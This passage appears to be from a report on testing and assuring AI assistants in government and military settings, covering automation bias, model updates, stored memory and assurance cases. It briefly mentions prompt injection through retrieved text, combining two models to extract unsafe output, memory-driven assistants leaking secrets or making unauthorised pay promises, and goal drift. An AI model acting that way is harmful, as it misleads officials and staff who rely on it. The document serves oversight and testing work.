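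When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn which model to trust. The model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. People tended to start out trusting and became sceptical only when they saw evidence of errors.

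The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an assistant would mislead officials, because the researchers instructed the model to win the argument and picked questions that students found hard. In a preliminary test, students chose the right answer from two options 47% of the time. But officials also turn to an assistant mainly for questions they find hard, and they may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right.

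Under-reliance was the larger problem among the Los Angeles caseworkers. With a perfect chatbot, a is 1 and joint accuracy is 1 − r, so the caseworkers' 65% accuracy on the hardest questions means r was 0.35. Gosciak and colleagues tested ten levels of chatbot accuracy. Caseworkers scored 73.2% on average with chatbots that were 80 to 93% accurate, and 76.3% with chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate. At that level of accuracy, the agency would gain more from helping staff recognise good advice than from buying a better chatbot.

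These studies don't yield a single value of c that every agency could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so each agency has to measure its own value of c.

### Explanations, uncertainty displays and training

Explanations from the assistant can either reduce over-reliance or make it worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they can make people trust wrong advice more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a link to the exact paragraph of a benefits rule lets a caseworker check a claim in seconds. A fluent rationale for a battle plan is less useful because it mostly adds claims that an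 officer has to take on trust.

Displays of uncertainty can help users rely on the assistant correctly in some tasks. They work best if they direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 200 outputs as doubtful, including 40 of the errors. A reviewer with time to check only 200 outputs carefully would find about ten errors by choosing at random, but could find up to 40 by checking the marked outputs. The other ten errors become harder to catch because unmarked outputs look reliable.

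A general warning that AI makes mistakes is less helpful because it can make people reject good advice as well as bad. If a warning raises c from 0.30 to 0.50 but also raises r from 0.02 to 0.06, users catch more errors, but their joint accuracy with an assistant that is right 90% of the time falls from 91.2% to 89.6%. Some researchers therefore measure sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, separately from general readiness to accept advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a chatbot quiz that used both measures.

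*Trusting the Tool* says that making people decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. This takes longer, which an agency that bought the assistant for speed may not accept. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments already decided before seeing the advice, so people who see it first may be more easily misled than those results suggest.

Training probably helps if it includes the assistant's failures. Patriot crews trained extensively, but their training rewarded fast reactions and trust. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The results from Jones and colleagues suggest adding quick feedback, so that people learn when to trust the assistant. An agency can draw on one set of planted errors for both training and testing, as long as it keeps some out of training for the test.

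### When the user's picture goes out of date

Users learn from training and experience where the assistant is strong and weak, and this knowledge misleads them if those strengths and weaknesses change. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and all its errors concern pensions. Staff know this, so they check its pension answers carefully and catch 70% of the errors. With r at 0.02, joint accuracy is 95.2%. An update then fixes the pension errors but introduces as many about housing, where staff check less carefully and catch only 10%. Joint accuracy drops to 89.2%, although the assistant's own accuracy is still 90%.

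Staff might take a long time to notice a shift from pensions to housing. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback failed to distinguish an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong, and this shift is far subtler. It is even harder to notice if the assistant stores memories of each user's work, because two colleagues' assistants may have different weaknesses, and one colleague's warning may not apply to the other's assistant.

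Stored memory can also make it hard for users to tell a system's inferences from observations. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that keeps the picture of a battle up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its earlier inferences together with the original observations, without marking which is which. The relieving officer can't tell how much of the picture came from observation, and so can't judge how far to trust it. The researchers conclude that supervisors of adaptive systems need both initial training and continual updates to their understanding, with support from the system itself.

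The West Point cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing" as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. Calibrated trust requires attention to test results, but if the assistant has changed since it was tested, this attention can lead careful users to trust the new version because of the old version's results.

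## Why test evidence expires when the assistant changes

When an agency relies on test results, it infers that an assistant that behaved well in a test will also behave well in use. As Richard and colleagues explain, testers examine one version of a system, under chosen conditions, on a sample of tasks and with chosen measures. The results apply to the system in use only as far as each of these matches reality.

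Suppose the invented benefits office repairs its assistant, tests it again in January and finds that caseworkers who use it now decide 85% of cases correctly. By June, the assistant has learned from caseworkers' edits to give short answers, and it has started to leave out exceptions. It has also stored notes on several hundred cases, which it uses when it handles new ones. The supplier has replaced the language model, the legislature has changed the rules on savings, and some of the most experienced caseworkers have retired. The 85% is still accurate for January's assistant, staff and rules, but nobody knows the figure for June.

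Learning, stored memory and a new model all change the assistant itself. New rules and new staff change the conditions in which it is used, so a test result can go out of date even if the software stays the same. The office will hear about a new law and may hear about a new model, but learning and memory change the assistant a little every day, so there is no obvious date on which to repeat the test.

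Defence researchers described this problem before language models became common. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) listed changes after fielding among ten recurring difficulties. Testers traditionally asked how well a system works today. If the system learns, they also have to predict how it might change, and periodically repeat old tests, known as regression tests, to check whether anything has got worse.

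*Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo, 2019) sorts systems by what can change after fielding. Nothing changes in a fixed system. A semi-mutable system updates its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and a mutable one may also change its algorithm. Other systems do their main training in the field. Assistants built on language models fit this scheme badly. The model may stay the same for months, which puts the assistant in the fixed category, the safest one, even though the notes the assistant stores steadily change its behaviour.

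### What testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues collected their 240 test practices from 26 documents and asked what each method assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions that agents weaken. One of these, that a person can supervise the system, depends on the users as much as on the software. The other seven concern only the software.

Sorting a system's behaviour into classes, as with the winter fuel questions, is harder when the system is an agent that recommends how to move military units. Suppose the agent proposes to transfer a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and to reassign the unit that screens the main force an hour before the main force goes into action. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and check only the harmless maintenance transfer. Even with a full list of units, testers can't list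 every move that an agent might build from them. They also have to judge the agent's steps, not only its final answer, because it can reach an acceptable plan through an unsafe action.

Testers also expect to know a system's inputs in advance, whereas an agent chooses many of its own. Richard and colleagues describe one that maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and decides which sensors to query. If it queries different sensors in calm and rough seas, testers can't easily tell whether a difference in its performance comes from the weather or from the choice of sensors. The agent also judges where its picture has gaps, so it won't look for information to fill a gap it has missed. Any text it retrieves may contain instructions planted by an adversary, which a check of the text's format would not detect.

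A system's connections to databases, tools and other systems are supposed to stay the same after the test. In a coalition, however, another country's system may join the network, with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. This immediately makes the certified list of connections and the agreed division of responsibility between countries out of date, even though engineers see it as a routine integration.

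Repeated trials are informative if they are independent draws from a stable process. An agent's early choices influence its later ones, so a small difference at the start can lead to a very different plan. Two staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and get different options even if neither made a mistake. Testers can still judge each plan individually, but to evaluate the system they have to measure how widely its plans vary.

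The assumption most relevant to a changing assistant is evidence currency, which means that old test results still describe the system now in use. Organisations usually protect it by freezing the model, recording every version and retesting after a declared change. None of these precautions catches changes in the assistant's stored memory. Suppose the system infers on Monday that a distant contact is a fishing boat. By Wednesday it may treat this as an established fact and stop directing sensors at the contact. The next watch officer then inherits the inference mixed with the system's observations. The configuration records correctly show the same software that was tested, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory at each handover would restore the tested system, but it would also remove the up-to-date picture that the officer needs.

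An assistant's objectives can also change. An agent may reorder priorities across several levels of command because of new intelligence, which is what its users want, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same in both cases, and lower levels reassign their units to match. Researchers have proposed measures of such goal drift, but none has become standard.

The last of the seven is that tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, yet the three may assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff officers would probably have noticed the conflict while negotiating with each other, but the agents have replaced those conversations. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe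 output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attackers chose the combination to cause harm, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often a command system would fail, but the experiment does show that models that test well separately can be unsafe together.

Some of these assumptions hold for simple assistants. An assistant that answers single questions from a fixed manual, with no memory, gets few inputs that testers can't foresee and has no sub-agents. Giving an agent more freedom makes it more useful but also makes these problems worse.

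The review has clear limits. Its 26 documents are public and come mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, so classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. The researchers also spoke to about a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. They ran no experiments and inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, so they can explain how old results could mislead but not how often they do.

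### Changes between model versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens when a supplier replaces a model. They put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points.

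| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
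| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made the assistant worse at some questions, even when its average score rose. Moving to GPT-5.5 raised the score for following instructions by 1.9 points, but results got reliably worse on 25 of the 300 tasks. An office whose daily work resembled those 25 tasks would have had worse results after upgrading.

Most offices would not find this out, because they would run each question only once on the old model and once on the new. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one run at random for each. Across three pairs of versions, there were 202 reliable regressions, but only 87 of them appeared in the single runs as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 changes from right to wrong were not reliable regressions. An office that relied on this comparison would have missed more than half of the reliable regressions,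 and about half of its alarms would have been doubtful or false.

These rates are probably higher than an office would see on routine questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, because researchers learn little about an upgrade from other questions. The damage also depends on how the office uses the output. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 3.9 points in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring allowed differences in format. A caseworker might not notice a misplaced heading, but it could break a program that reads the assistant's answers.

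An assistant's behaviour can change greatly without a new model name to alert the office. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their October 2025 results with another project's from August. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, but ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change.

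The name in question was "gpt-5-chat-latest". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that a provider can redirect a name of this type to an updated version. An agency can avoid that by requesting a dated version where the supplier offers one, but only until the supplier retires it. Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat application. Testers normally use the programming interface because they can automate it, while staff may use the application, so even a result from the same day could fail to apply to the assistant that staff use.

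Smaller changes are easier to miss. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 through its chat interface on 29 days. On six days in September, its comments were about 16% longer, it rated proposed reforms as having smaller effects, and it gave a later date when asked how recent its knowledge was. The researchers suspect that the provider was running a different model or configuration under the same name, which users could have noticed only by asking the model about itself. Its scores for presidential actions changed little overall, so a test that used only those scores might have missed the change.

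This is also a record-keeping problem for government offices. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one people are using. An auditor could then find every document in order and still have no evidence about the current assistant.

To detect a change, testers have to know how much an unchanged model varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of OpenAI models from 2023 in which the same version, when asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. So if an old and a new version disagreed on 7% of answers, the upgrade might have changed nothing. These figures come from old models, so an office would have to measure how much its own model varies.

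The model used as a judge can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of language models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, and the size and direction of the change differed from one update to the next. The judge in the earlier example passed 40% of wrong answers and gave the better assistant a score of about 92%. If an update made the judge pass only 20% of wrong answers, the same assistant would score about 90%, and the office would see an apparent decline even though the assistant had not changed. If the office updated the assistant and the judge together, it could not tell which update had changed the score.

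### Changes through stored memory

Memory can change an assistant's behaviour while the model stays the same. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, and real e-mail from the energy company Enron. They loaded an assistant's memory with the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage they asked the same 40 questions, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They also asked the same model these questions with an empty memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the model answered safely with an empty memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

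In one of their examples, an assistant processed two e-mails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a different employee £25,000. It summarised them in its memory as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it replied "You will receive £20,000." Both e-mails were genuine and nobody attacked the system. A test on the first day would not have caught the fault, because the assistant had not yet stored the summary on which it based that promise.

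Unsafe answers generally became more common as memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30 to 50% in the medical and university scenarios for assistants that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10 to 20%, for assistants that relied on recent interactions. These rates come from questions that at least one design had already failed in a pilot, so they are far higher than an office should expect. A random sample of harmless questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the stored interactions did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount and content of memory matter more than the order.

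The Enron e-mails also show how changes in an assistant's surroundings can confuse the measurement. As the company headed for collapse, its messages became more numerous and more sensitive, and violations kept increasing even for an assistant without memory. A simple chart of violations over time would therefore have made the effect of the changing mail look like an effect of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues could separate the two effects only because they kept the questions fixed.

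The same researchers tested programming agents that keep notes in ordinary files. They filled the notes with harmless records of routine work and gave the agents 20 tasks that involved passwords or similar secrets. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and software platform. When its notes were fullest, GPT-5.4 exposed secrets in about two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on the other. Twenty tasks are too few to measure these rates precisely, but an increase in all seven combinations is harder to dismiss.

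*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that learn from experience. In simulated household tasks, the agents acted less safely when they retrieved more records of their earlier work, even though each record was harmless. Checking every new record for dangerous content would therefore not be enough to keep such agents safe.

Usefulness can decline as well as safety. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that repeatedly summarised memory helped at first but eventually made an agent perform worse than it did with no memory. An agency that ran a three-month pilot might see only the improvement. RADAR's tests would also have missed such a reversal, because they compared one trained version with an untrained one.

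### How much old results are still worth

After an update, an office can still give its old test results some weight, since the new model may resemble the old one. Statisticians call one method for doing this the power prior. Suppose the old assistant answered 3,000 questions without a failure. If its failure rate was p, the probability of this was (1 − p)^3000. To give the old results a tenth of their full weight, a statistician raises this expression to the power 0.1, which gives (1 − p)^300, so they count as much as 300 new questions answered without a failure.

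The original trials showed with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, that the failure rate was below 0.1%. After the discount, they support only the claim that it is below 1%. To get back to 0.1%, the office needs about 2,700 new trials without a failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging them all will take 450 hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,400 new trials, or 740 hours.

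This work recurs with every update, because each one reduces the accumulated evidence to a tenth. Four updates a year would require 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one expert. An office could save time by using a model as a judge, but it would then have to check the judge whenever that model changed.

These figures are also optimistic because the 3/n rule treats trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make a test without failures look far better than it is.

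Counting the old trials at a tenth of their value is a judgement. If the office counted them at half, it would need 1,500 new trials, which take 250 hours. If it ignored them, it would need 3,000, which take 500 hours. Counting them at a tenth saves only 50 hours over ignoring them, so an office with doubts about the new model might as well start again. Counting them at half saves another 200 hours, which gives a busy office a reason to choose the higher figure. Somebody who doesn't have to pay for the testing should probably choose the discount, and should do so before seeing the new results.

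There is a formula for the best discount, but it needs information that the office lacks. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, asked which weight would give the most accurate predictions of new data on average. For results that are simply right or wrong, the answer is:

1/E = 1/N + 2D

N is the number of old trials, E is the number of new trials they are worth, and D measures how far the old and new failure rates differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the failure rate moves from 2% to 3%, D is about 0.0019. The 3,000 old trials are then worth about 240 new ones, or 8% as many, which is close to the discount in the example. Even a million old trials would be worth fewer than 260. If the two rates are identical, D is zero and the old trials count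 in full.

So a modest change in the assistant can make a very long record almost worthless. Calculating D requires the new failure rate, which is what the office is testing to find out. Reznik notes that a rough estimate of D is good enough for prediction. A safety assessor may still want to give the old record less weight than the formula does, because the formula treats overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate only as prediction errors, while an overconfident claim about safety can hurt people.

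### People and ordinary software also change

Governments already certify people, who change all the time. Pilots pick up bad habits, forget procedures and grow older, but they keep their licences as long as they pass regular checks. Regulators also don't make developers of ordinary software restart certification from scratch after every update. If certification required a subject that never changed, almost nobody could fly or practise medicine, so it would be unfair to hold assistants to that standard.

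The comparison with people works best for memory. Like a new colleague, an assistant with stored notes changes gradually with its own experience, so repeated checks make sense for both. The comparison works less well when a supplier replaces the model. An update can make every copy of an assistant forget an exception at once, whereas a caseworker who forgets one doesn't make colleagues forget it too. An update can also improve an assistant overall while making it much worse at, say, 5% of its job, which rarely happens to people overnight. According to Haugh and colleagues, testers traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense to keep equipment safe. An examiner can assume that a trainee pilot has a great deal of common sense and test only the rest, but testers don't know what they can leave out when they test a language model.

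Ordinary software is easier to retest because programmers can see which lines they have changed, trace what depends on them, and concentrate on the affected parts. With a new language model, nobody can trace which answers will change. Haugh and colleagues warn that even with ordinary software, any change to a system verified by mathematical proof may invalidate the proof unless the developers redo the work.

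Some regulators accept an older system as evidence for its replacement. In the United States, the makers of certain medical devices can show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) mentions several such ideas, including "proven in use". An office could make the same argument by pointing out that the new model outscores the old one on every public benchmark.

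In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined how much this argument can prove. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails on one task in a thousand and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 10%. This extreme case assumes that a worse system would fail every time, which a handful of tests would rule out. Even so, the assessor's doubt about the new system affects the result far more than the old system's low failure rate does.

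The old record can mislead even if the new system is certainly better. For example, suppose an assessor thought the old system was equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one task in ten. The developers then repair the worst faults, so the new system is equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one task in a thousand. It passes 100 tests. An assessor who reuses the beliefs about the old system will put the expected failure rate at about one in 375,000, because a system that failed on one task in ten would almost certainly have failed at least one test. But the repair made any remaining faults harder to find. A system that fails on one task in a thousand passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, so passing them is only weak evidence that the new system is faultless. The correct estimate is about one in 2,100.

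The reply therefore holds quite well for an assistant, such as a search tool, that keeps a fixed model, stores nothing and changes only in its ordinary code. It holds poorly if the model can change without notice or memory keeps growing. The comparison with pilots also counts against leaving old results in force indefinitely, because a pilot has to pass a new medical examination after a set period even if nobody has noticed a change. The retests that Richard and colleagues found in common practice depend on a declared change to the system, but an assistant's memory fills without any such declaration.

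## Arguing from evidence to a claim about the system in use

The benefits office has a good test result from January and needs to know whether it still holds in June. To build an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them, the office would have to write down why the January result should still apply. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what people have observed about the system, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

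A claim needs evidence to be more than an assertion, and test reports that aren't tied to a claim satisfy a procedure without helping anyone judge the system. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that contain claims and evidence but connect them badly, because these look complete. Certification standards often leave out the connection. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, they essentially specify only which evidence developers must produce, and the main novelty of an assurance case is its explicit argument.

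Weapons engineers already depend on such arguments. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that the US military fields systems containing explosives or propellants only after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure very low, typically below one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, so engineers have to combine tests with other knowledge of the system.

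### Toulmin's scheme

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a scheme for laying out everyday arguments, which rarely amount to proofs. The benefits office could use it like this:

- Grounds: in January, caseworkers with the assistant decided 85% of the test cases correctly.
- Claim: caseworkers with the assistant probably decide about 85% of this month's cases correctly.
- Warrant: people do about as well in ordinary work as in a trial if the assistant, the rules and the kind of case are the same.
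- Rebuttal: the warrant fails if the assistant has stored new notes or received a new model, or if caseworkers took extra care because they knew they were in a trial.

A critic can accept the 85% and still reject the claim by disputing the warrant. The office can also use the rebuttal to identify what to investigate. If it can't rule out new notes, it can test again or make a weaker claim.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses' framework

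The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, has developed assurance cases for military systems that learn. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), an IDA paper, compares approving such a system to issuing a driving licence. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and purposes, and it is based on evidence that falls well short of proof, such as a road test and the driver's record. Similarly, a reconnaissance drone might first be licensed to fly in light winds over flat ground, then in stronger winds or around obstacles, and finally in both conditions together.

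Tate (2020), in *T&E of Cognitive EW*, applied this thinking to cognitive electronic warfare. Electronic warfare is the contest over radio and radar signals, including jamming, and cognitive systems use software that can learn to recognise new threats and plan responses. Much of their job is to perceive and act for themselves rather than to draft something for a person to accept, so they are not cognitive assistants.

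Tate argues that the usual sources of confidence are not enough for such a system. It has too many possible states to test exhaustively. Statistical experiments require that testers know which factors matter and that behaviour changes smoothly between the tested points, and neither condition holds. Adding a human partner multiplies both the states and the factors.

He therefore starts from the ways the system could become unsafe or unreliable, fail its mission or escape control, whether the cause is an enemy, the environment or a teammate. He traces each danger to the inputs that could produce it, such as sensors, training data, the software's model of the world, and messages between people and the machine. A convincing case has to deal with all of them.

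Tate's six steps also suit an assistant that drafts supply plans for an army brigade:

| Step | What Tate asks for | Example for the supply assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first guess at how people and machine will work together | The assistant drafts a plan, and a logistics officer corrects and issues it |
| 2 | Testable requirements | No plan may let a unit's water fall below two days' supply |
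| 3 | Test oracles, including some for internal behaviour | A program recalculates stocks, and experienced planners judge the timing |
| 4 | An outline of the assurance case and the evidence it needs | Most drafts are sound, and officers catch most of the remaining errors |
| 5 | The measurements and instruments that will supply this evidence | Logs of the records the assistant read and the changes officers made |
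| 6 | The evidence itself, with repetition of the earlier steps as needed | Drafts for past exercises, then trials with planted errors |

Developers outline the argument before gathering evidence, while they can still build in the instruments to collect it. If nobody has arranged to record officers' corrections, the project may reach its final review with thousands of approved plans and no record of how many errors the officers caught. Tate and colleagues add that a change in requirements creates a "double effort", since developers have to redo the argument as well as the design.

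The order of work and the treatment of the human partner as part of the system also apply to assistants. The demand for instruments inside the "black box" is harder to apply. In Tate's example, an analysis of NVIDIA's self-steering software found that the software almost ignored the road surface and relied on other features. But an agency that rents a language model can usually log only which documents and tools the assistant used. Tate's briefing is also a plan for building cases and contains no finished case for an electronic-warfare system.

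Some evidence can come from limited use. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA paper, suggests treating systems that are hard to certify like medical residents. The military would first field the least risky skill under supervision, and record what the system would have done with riskier ones. The supply assistant could draft water deliveries and also produce ammunition plans that nobody would carry out, but that planners could compare with the real ones.

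### Putting numbers on an argument

Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville tried to turn Toulmin's scheme into a method for validating systems that adapt and learn. In *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (Mesmer, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022), they sort warrants into four kinds. People may believe a claim because someone with knowledge or authority vouches for it (agreement), or because they have examined or tested the system (inspection), reasoned or simulated (analysis), or taken steps to make the claim true (construction).

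Each kind of warrant has its own critical questions. For an expert's opinion, a critic would ask whether the claim lies within the expert's field. For an analogy, a critic would ask whether the two systems, tasks and environments are similar enough. The benefits office argues by analogy when it reasons from January to June.

Mesmer and colleagues also give each warrant a probability of being "apt", meaning suitable as a basis for a conclusion in the case at hand. For example, they suggest a probability of 0.8 that "All birds fly" is an apt warrant for concluding that Ernie the bird can fly, because he might be a penguin.

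Their worked example concerns the wheels of a robot vacuum cleaner. A six-spoke design costs $100,000 and will certainly hold, while a three-spoke design costs $40,000 and may break. A wheel that holds is worth $100,000 to the firm. A simulation suggests that three spokes are too weak, but an expert distrusts the simulation. The engineers think the expert's objection is apt with probability 0.8. They give the simulation a 0.2 chance of being apt if so, and 0.6 if not. (The text says 0.4 instead of 0.2, but only 0.2 produces the published results.) They then put the chance that the wheels will hold at 0.4 if the simulation is apt and 0.1 if it isn't:

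P(simulation apt) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28

P(wheels hold) = 0.28 × 0.4 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.184

The three-spoke design is then worth 0.184 × $100,000 − $40,000 = −$21,600, so the firm should choose six spokes. Mesmer and colleagues add a strength test that the engineers expect the wheels to pass. With the test, the probability rises to 0.688 and the design's value to $28,800, and they conclude that the test is worth up to that amount.

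This conclusion is wrong, because nobody has run the test yet. Engineers who expect a pass should already have more confidence in the wheels, so 0.184 and 0.688 can't both be their confidence before the test. A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the engineers start from 0.184, even a perfect test would reveal sound wheels only 18.4% of the time and save $60,000 each time, so it is worth at most about $11,000. If they start from 0.688, the maximum is about $12,500. An agency would make the same mistake if it counted a scheduled trial as support for an assistant before seeing the result.

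Rushby (2017) reports that two NASA researchers examined 12 other proposals for calculating confidence and, by altering the proposers' own examples, showed that every method can give implausible results. He thinks this is because the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use probability as only one of four ways to assess a case. They also consider its logical soundness, its response to challenges and the risks that remain.

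The wheel and the Mars rover in the Alabama team's other examples do not learn, and the team had not yet built its proposed editing tool. The critical questions are the most useful part of the framework, and an agency can ask them without any software.

### Ten narrower claims for agents

A broad claim, such as "this agent is safe for military planning", needs more support than current tests can give, because agents weaken the assumptions behind those tests. Richard and colleagues therefore derive ten narrower claims:

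| Claim | What testers have to show | What they can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded role | The agent deserves trust for a stated job in a stated setting | Samples from a declared range of conditions |
| Sound path | They can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan behind an acceptable answer | Reviews of each step, partly automatic |
| Rule checks | High-consequence actions pass a check against explicit rules before the agent commits to them | Programs that block forbidden actions |
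| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state |
| Diagnosis | They can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, and experiments that alter stored memories |
| Correction | Authorised corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Early methods for tracing and repairing memories |
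| Composition | Confidence in single agents also holds for the team, or they can measure and explain the difference | The same scenarios with differently organised teams |
| Interfaces | They can observe and describe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Attribution | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread | Planted faults |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that arise only in the team | Measures of drift, with unproven thresholds |

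Richard and colleagues think the first three claims can be recovered, along with a measured range of variation between runs, once the methods mature. Rule checks seem closest to practical use. A checker blocks any forbidden output before it becomes an action, so testers don't have to predict every plan. But it needs exact rules, such as "never plan a convoy on a closed road"; an instruction like "support the main attack" is too vague to check easily.

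A bounded role is harder to define for a military planner than for a self-driving car. The car's developers can list the weather, speeds and types of road they designed it for, and sample from that list. The planner's conditions also depend on an enemy who is trying to create unexpected ones.

Testers can check an agent's path by looking at which tools it used, in what order and with what inputs. Using another model to judge the path is quicker but risky. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning can change a judge's verdict. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to finding cases for people to review than to certification.

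The evidence for diagnosis and correction is weaker. A log can show that an agent read a note before it changed its plan, but not that the note caused the change. Testers can alter the note and run the task again, but they often don't know where the note came from, because few systems record this. Corrections may also arrive after other agents have copied the mistake and acted on it.

Claims about teams of agents have the least support. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so the tests could not distinguish an improvement from chance. A check at each handover between agents can reject malformed messages but will pass well-formed messages that are wrong.

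Many of these methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The ten claims also don't cover whether people can supervise the agent, which Richard and colleagues leave to future research. The argument for an assistant therefore needs a further claim that its users can supervise it.

### A short case for the supply assistant

Suppose the brigade wants to use its assistant for routine deliveries by road. A serious error is one that would leave a unit short of fuel, water or ammunition. The main claim is that no more than 2% of the plans officers issue over the next three months will contain a serious error. All the test results here are invented.

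| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts only routine road deliveries | It refused all 300 other requests in a test | An officer describes an unusual task as routine |
| No draft breaks a written rule on loads, roads or reserves | A separate program checks every draft, and it blocked all 1,000 faulty drafts in a test | The road or stock records are out of date |
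| At most 6.4% of drafts that pass this check contain a serious error | Planners found 12 such errors in 300 drafts | The assistant's stored notes have changed its behaviour (weakest link) |
| Officers miss at most 28% of these errors | They missed 20 of 100 planted errors | Officers have more plans to check, or real errors are harder to spot |

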